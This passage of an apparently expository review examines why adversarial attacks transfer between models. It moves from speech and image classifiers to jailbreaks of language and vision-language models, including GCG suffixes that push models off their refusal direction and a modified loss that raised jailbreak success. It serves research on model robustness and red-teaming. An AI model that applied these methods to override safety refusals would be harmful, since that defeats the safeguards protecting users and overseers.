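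To isolate the effect of pretraining, the researchers compared Wav2Vec2 models with and without it, this time using one source model and counting matching characters. Two random sentences match on 15% to 20% of their characters. Attacks between separately pretrained models with the same fine-tuning data scored 25% to 47%, while attacks between pretrained and unpretrained models, in either direction, did no better than chance. The unpretrained models were also less accurate at recognizing speech, but pretrained models with little fine-tuning were about as inaccurate and were still vulnerable. This is good evidence that self-supervised pretraining matters, though its effect was modest. Between these pretrained models, only 0% to 11% of whole words matched. The higher scores in the table came from a longer search on two source models.

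One comparison in this study comes close to varying the pretraining corpus alone. Two Wav2Vec2 Large models had the same design and were trained on the same transcribed recordings, but the first was pretrained on 960 hours of unlabeled audiobooks and the second on 60,000. Attacks made on the second model transferred better to four of five other pretrained models, by 13 to 22 points. Two of those four were pretrained on the same 960 hours as the first model, so sharing a corpus with the target does not explain the advantage. However, the attack also worked less well on the first model itself, matching 67% of characters compared with 97% on the second, which could explain the lower transfer.

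The same source, trained on 60,000 hours of audiobooks, did best on the Common Voice model, where 57% of characters matched. The researchers had retrained that model's last layer on one hour of audiobook speech, but nearly all its training data differed from the source's.

Olivier and colleagues think that self-supervised models resemble each other because their task is demanding. A recognizer can transcribe speech using only some of the information in a recording, and two recognizers may rely on different parts of it. A model that predicts the sound itself must capture most of the information, so two such models should have more features in common. The researchers did not measure this overlap directly.

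### Neither necessary nor sufficient

Identical training data does not guarantee transfer. Olivier and colleagues trained five small speech recognizers on the same transcribed recordings, changing only the random seed. They tried to make each recognizer write one extra word, "But", at the start of a sentence. Each attack worked at least 96% of the time on the recognizer it was designed for, but only 18% of the time, on average, on the others. Chang and colleagues trained small language models on identical data and found that they also had different weaknesses. Schaeffer and colleagues found that jailbreak images usually did not transfer between vision-language models, although many of the models had the same encoder, the same starting language model and overlapping training data.

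Shared training examples are not strictly necessary for transfer either. Attacks transferred to the Common Voice recognizer from a model trained on audiobooks, and adversarial digits fooled classifiers trained on a different set of digits from the source model's. But in both cases the two models had trained on the same kind of data, English speech or handwritten digits, so these results don't show that attacks would transfer between models trained on entirely different material.

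Shared training data makes transfer more likely, most clearly when one model learns from another's answers, but it cannot by itself explain why adversarial text transfers more readily than adversarial images. Many of the Prismatic projectors had learned from the same images, so differences in their data don't explain why adversarial images failed to transfer between them. There may have been too little data to determine how a projector responds to unusual images. If so, the amount and variety of training data matter more than the overlap.

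Pretraining language models from scratch could test whether transfer depends more on the overlap between models' training text or on the amount of it. Researchers would keep the design, tokenizer and safety training fixed and train the models on the same web text, on two separate halves of it, or on much smaller samples. If overlap matters most, adversarial suffixes should transfer better between models trained on the same text than between models trained on separate halves. If the amount matters most, transfer should be about equal in those two cases and fall when the samples shrink.

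## Fragile features that different models share

Models trained on similar data could share weaknesses if those weaknesses come from patterns in the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that many weaknesses do. In their theory, image classifiers rely partly on patterns that do predict the right label but are too faint for people to notice and easy for an attacker to reverse. If two classifiers have learned the same pattern, noise that reverses it will fool both.

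### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The definitions are simplest for a classifier with two classes, labeled *y* = 1 and *y* = −1. A feature is any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. It is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, so that for some ρ > 0

average of *y* · *f*(*x*) ≥ ρ.

It is robustly useful if this still holds, for some γ > 0, after an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ to every image:

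average of [minimum over δ of *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] ≥ γ.

A useful but non-robust feature meets the first condition, but its average under attack is negative, so the attacker can make it point to the wrong class.

Suppose one feature measures the shape of an animal's ears and another measures a faint texture in its fur. On normal photographs, the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is 0.9 for the ears and 0.5 for the texture. If the allowed noise can shift the ear feature by 0.2 and the texture feature by 0.8, the averages under attack fall to 0.7 and −0.3. Ordinary training uses both features because both improve accuracy, and nothing in its loss penalizes fragility.

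### Learning from images that look mislabeled

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether adversarial noise contains real features by training a network on pictures in which only the noise matched the label. They took a training photograph, say of a dog, picked another class, say cat, and added faint noise until an ordinary ResNet-50 classified the picture as a cat, then labeled it "cat". After doing this to the whole training set, they trained a new network on the altered pictures and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels. If the noise had worked only because of accidents in the first network's weights, the new network could not have learned anything about real cats from it.

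They chose the new labels in two ways. The first was to assign labels at random, which makes a picture's visible content useless for predicting its label. The second was to give every picture the label of the next class on the list. This is a harder test, because a network that learned from the visible content would then misclassify normal pictures, for example by labelling dogs as frogs.

| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 photographs, % | Accuracy on normal photographs of nine animal groups, % |
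|---|---|---|
| Normal photographs | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered, random labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered, next class's label | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, so the noise carried information about the classes. As a control, the researchers made the noise with a network trained to resist adversarial attacks. A classifier trained on those pictures, each labelled as the next class, got only 5.8% of normal photographs right but matched the shifted labels 65.5% of the time. It had learned from the visible content, because this noise contained little to learn from.

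The random-label result somewhat overstates the case. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) found that robust features also leak into the noise and can explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy. Leakage is less of a concern when each picture is labeled as the next class, because the original picture's robust features would then lead a model away from the right answer.

Ilyas and colleagues then trained five architectures on the pictures altered with ResNet-50 and labeled as the next class. The better an architecture did on normal photographs after this training, the more often attacks made with ResNet-50 worked on a normally trained network of the same architecture. Attacks aimed at a particular wrong label showed the same pattern. Five architectures are too few to rule out other causes, since architectures differ in many ways.

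Wang and colleagues' benchmark of image attacks is consistent with this link. The MI-FGSM attack, optimized on ResNet-50, fooled three other convolutional networks 49.6% of the time on average and four vision transformers 22.8% of the time. The two types of network may rely on different fragile features. But GRA, a better search method also run on ResNet-50, fooled the two groups 83.3% and 63.0% of the time, so they must also share many fragile features.

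### Attacks that contain no useful feature

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial noise that fails both tests. He trained a source network and ten more networks of the same design, then searched for noise that minimizes

loss = *L*(source, wrong label) + average over the ten of *L*(network, correct label).

The first term makes the source network give the chosen wrong label, and the second keeps the other ten networks correct, so the noise cannot rely on anything that fools them all. He tested the noise on a newly trained network that was not used in the search, and repeated the relabeling experiment with the next class's labels.

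| Result | Ordinary attack, % | Nakkiran's attack, % |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen wrong label on the source network | 99.9 | 99.3 |
| Same wrong label on a new network | 82.5 | 1.7 |
| New classifier trained on the altered pictures: correct labels | 33.2 | 2.8 |
| The same classifier: shifted labels | 27.3 | 70.8 |

His noise works almost perfectly on the source network, but it hardly transfers, and a new classifier trained on it learns nothing about the real classes. Both columns use the same source network, pictures and attacker's goal, so the kind of noise depends only on how the attacker searches for it.

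In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues say they never claimed that all adversarial examples exploit useful features. They add that Nakkiran's data fit their trend, since noise that teaches a new network nothing also doesn't transfer. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls attacks like Nakkiran's "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. Unlike attacks on useful features, bugs tend not to transfer. The distinction isn't defined by transfer, because the relabeling experiment identifies useful features without testing the attack on another model.

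Nakkiran also objects that the formal definition of a non-robust feature is empty. If *b* measures a faint pattern that never occurs in normal photographs, adding 5*b* to any useful feature leaves it just as useful on normal data but lets an attacker reverse it. The result meets the formal definition of a useful non-robust feature, although nothing in the data connects *b* to the label. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their definition allows such combinations, but reply that a classifier could not have learned to label normal photographs from such noise, so the relabeling experiment supports a stronger claim than the one in the definition.

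Bugs can arise even when the data contains no fragile pattern. Nakkiran trained a network to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear rule for this task withstands changes of up to 0.9 on a scale where black and white are 2 apart. The network was robust after one pass through the training data. By the end of training, it had memorized the wrong labels, and a change of 0.01 flipped its answer on almost every test image.

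### Shared directions

Researchers can measure how much two classifiers' weaknesses overlap. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, counted the mutually perpendicular directions in which a small change fools a network. If the loss is roughly linear and the attacker may make a change *k* times as large as the smallest one that works along the gradient, there are about *k*² such directions, or about 25 when *k* is 5.

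In tests on a simple network for handwritten digits, an average of 44 directions fooled the network, and 25 of these also fooled a second network. For two convolutional networks, the numbers were 15 and 2. The networks' decision boundaries were also close together. In the adversarial direction, a typical digit lay 1.64 from the attacked network's boundary, while the boundaries of two ordinary networks were on average 0.32 apart, so an attack that goes slightly past the first boundary will usually cross the second.

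Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a formula for how much a transferred attack raises the target's loss. If the attacker takes a step of length ε along the source's gradient, then for small steps

increase in the target's loss ≈ ε × |*g*(target)| × cos(*g*(source), *g*(target)),

where *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The size of the target's gradient measures how sensitive that model is to any attack. The cosine measures how well the two models' gradients align. Demontis and colleagues add a third factor, how much the source's loss changes when someone retrains the source on a different sample of the same data. Simpler models tend to have steadier losses and so to be better sources.

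Liu and colleagues found that attacks can transfer between large classifiers whose gradients are almost perpendicular, and the formula helps to explain how. If the cosine between the two gradients is 0.05, an attacker needs a step 20 times as long as in a direct attack. The resulting change may still be too faint to see if the target is very sensitive, though the linear approximation becomes less reliable as the step grows.

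Two accurate models can also be fragile in different ways. Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear and a quadratic model to tell threes from sevens, and more than 60% of attacks transferred between them. They then altered the two center pixels so that their values had opposite signs in every three and the same sign in every seven. A quadratic model can multiply the two values and identify the digit from the sign of the product, but a linear model cannot. After training on the altered digits, both models were still easy to fool, but no longer with the same noise. The attack on the quadratic model flipped the sign of the center pixels, and it did not transfer because the linear model had never learned to use them. Since this feature was perfectly predictive, an attack's failure to transfer does not prove that it exploits a bug rather than a real feature of the data.

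### The refusal direction

For language models, the best-studied candidate for a fragile feature is the refusal direction. At a chosen layer, let *a* be the model's vector at the last token of a prompt. Then

*v* = average *a* over harmful prompts − average *a* over harmless prompts.

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues showed that adding *v* to a model's vectors makes the model refuse harmless prompts, and that subtracting *v* makes it less likely to refuse harmful ones. The vector's component along *v* is a useful feature by the definition above, because it separates harmful from harmless prompts on ordinary data. It is also non-robust if a short suffix can reverse it, though a suffix is easier to notice than faint noise.

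Ball and colleagues measured what their suffixes do to this feature in Qwen 2.5, Vicuna, Llama 2 and Llama 3.2. For each pair of a request and a suffix, they computed

push = *a*(request) · *v* − *a*(request + suffix) · *v*,

which is how far the suffix moves the model away from refusal. They also computed the orthogonal shift, the length of the part of the change that is perpendicular to *v*. If *v* = (1, 0) and a suffix moves the vector from (4, 1) to (1, 3), the push is 3 and the orthogonal shift is 2.

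The 10,000 suffixes for each model came from 100 requests, with 100 random seeds each. The researchers tried every suffix on the 99 requests it was not made for, which gave 990,000 pairs per model. They then estimated how each measure changes the odds of success. In the table, a value of 21 means that an increase of one standard deviation in the measure multiplies the odds by 21, which would raise a success rate of 1% to about 17%. A value below 1 means that the increase lowers the odds.

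| Measure | Qwen 2.5 | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 | Llama 3.2 suffixes on Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push away from refusal | 21 | 32 | 37 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| Orthogonal shift | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| How far the plain request points toward refusal | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

A stronger push correlates with more success in every column. The orthogonal shift has a smaller effect, and its sign depends on the model. For Llama 3.2, the effect of the plain request is too small to distinguish from chance. Similarity between the request a suffix was made for and the request it was tried on explained less than 5% of the variation in success. This suggests the suffixes mostly act on refusal in general rather than on one topic.

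The correlation with the push is partly to be expected, because a model that is about to comply will probably show less of its refusal signal, whatever the cause. Ball and colleagues therefore changed GCG's loss to reward a larger push on Llama 3.2. At the best of six settings, successes rose from 552 to 855 among 40,000 pairs (1.4% to 2.1%). Stronger rewards reduced them. The push seems to contribute to success, but this test covered transfer between requests on one model, not between models.

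The table has no column for Qwen's suffixes on Llama 3.2 because so few succeeded that the analysis found no clear effects. The formula from Demontis and colleagues may explain this asymmetry between the two models. The cosine between two gradients is the same in both directions, so if only alignment mattered, transfer would be equally good both ways. In the formula, the difference must therefore come from the target's sensitivity or from the source. Qwen's weakness against its own suffixes suggests that it comes from sensitivity, though a formula for tiny continuous changes is only a rough guide to swapping tokens.

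Every safety-trained model has a refusal direction that attackers can target, but the same string won't necessarily work on all of them. Each model represents this direction in its own coordinates, so one string moves two models away from refusal only if both respond to it in similar ways. Ball and colleagues did not examine which parts of a suffix cause this shift.

### Gibberish that other models understand

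If suffixes transfer because they contain shared features, strings that look meaningless to people should sometimes mean the same thing to several models. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, tested this with harmless text. They shuffled the words of a passage, added punctuation, and ran a search much like GCG for a gibberish version *x* that maximizes

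sum over models and tasks of log *p*(original passage | *x*, task),

where a task is an instruction such as translating *x* back into natural language. The source models were Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B.

They then asked five other models questions about the passages. The models could not answer from memory because the passages described things that don't exist. Average accuracy was 98% with the original text, 80% with the gibberish and 54% with the shuffled words from which the search had started. For GPT-4o, the figures were 98%, 88% and 61%. On simple arithmetic problems, the averages were 88%, 54% and 27%. The search had evidently made the text more useful even to models it hadn't used.

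These gibberish strings keep many words of the original, and the model that the researchers examined responded mainly to those words. The search did much worse when it was not allowed to use them. The strings are closer to damaged messages that many models can repair than to noise with a hidden meaning.

Duan and colleagues also ran a rough counterpart of the relabeling experiment. They fine-tuned models on gibberish versions of mathematics problems, paired with the correct answers, and tested them on new gibberish problems. Average accuracy was 31.8%, compared with 20.6% after training on the normal versions and 11.9% after training with random tokens in place of the problems. This suggests that the gibberish has regularities that models can learn and apply to new problems. But the gibberish still contains real words, so the result is weaker evidence for hidden features than what Ilyas and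 colleagues found for images.

*Unnatural language processing* (2023), by contrast, reports that machine-generated prompts activate different units in a language model than human-written prompts do, and that some of these units respond to unnatural input across many tasks. It suggests that models may share these pathways because their architectures are similar and their web data overlaps. Jailbreak suffixes could work through words that the model repairs, through shared responses to strange text, or through bugs in one model, and a single suffix may combine all three. Neither study tested which of these mechanisms overrides a refusal.

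### Do jailbreak images exploit bugs?

The theory explains transfer between classifiers well. It also helps explain why Gupta and colleagues' noise transferred equally well whether they used one copy of a classifier or seven, since one copy would already contain the shared features. Jailbreak images are harder to explain. Vision-language models also learn from overlapping data, so noise that exploits useful features should transfer between them too, but jailbreak images often don't.

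The theory can explain the failures only with the added assumption that the usual search for jailbreak images finds bugs in how a model connects images to text. The definition of a useful feature gives a reason to expect this. The label to predict here is whether the model should comply or refuse. The wording of a request predicts that well, but the accompanying image probably predicts almost nothing in models like the Prismatic ones, which learned to refuse from text and were then trained mostly on ordinary questions about pictures. If no image feature is useful for predicting refusal, the attacker has none to reverse and must find a bug instead.

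This would also explain why, in Nie and colleagues' tests, embedding-matching noise defeated the safety checks of several commercial models at once, since a picture's features do predict whether it is unsafe.

Several results from Schaeffer and colleagues support the premise. Their jailbreak image lost nearly all its effect as the source model trained further on the same data. Such training should preserve a feature that helps the model but could remove a quirk of its weights. The partial transfer between closely related models also supports the premise, because models with nearly the same weights should share some bugs. Lin and colleagues' study of overfitting adds further support, because it measured sensitivity to tiny weight changes.

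Nakkiran chose noise that kept ten classifiers correct, and it also left a new classifier unaffected, so the new one must share most of its weaknesses with the ten. By contrast, Schaeffer and colleagues found images that jailbroke eight vision-language models together but failed on others, so what those eight had in common was not enough to predict how another model would respond. The comparison is loose because Nakkiran's classifiers all had the same design and training data, whereas the vision-language models differed in both encoder and language model.

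Images optimized on Chameleon, which has no projector, also failed to transfer, so the bug cannot always be in a projector. Not every jailbreak image can depend on a bug, since UltraBreak's images worked on several other models. Their letter-like shapes may be a useful feature. As with Nakkiran's noise, the result depends on how the attacker searches. Failed images may instead exploit real features that only the source model has learned, like the marks in the center of the digits.

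None of these studies applied the relabeling test to jailbreak images. The test does not carry over directly because no normal photograph has "comply" as its correct label. Researchers could instead test a harmless behavior, such as answering in German. They could optimize many images to make one model answer in German, train a second model to do so when it sees them, and then show the second model new images optimized for the same purpose on a third model. If the second model answered in German for the new images but not for images optimized for some other behavior, the first and third models would have to share a feature that the noise exploits.

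An easier experiment would use the measurements of Ball and colleagues. Researchers could compute the refusal direction separately in a source and a target model, then measure how far one jailbreak image moves each model along its own direction. If the image moves only the source, the target does not respond to the pattern, as both the bug premise and the unshared-feature explanation predict. If it moves both equally far and the target still refuses, this would be evidence against the bug premise, because the two models would share the response that the attack exploits.
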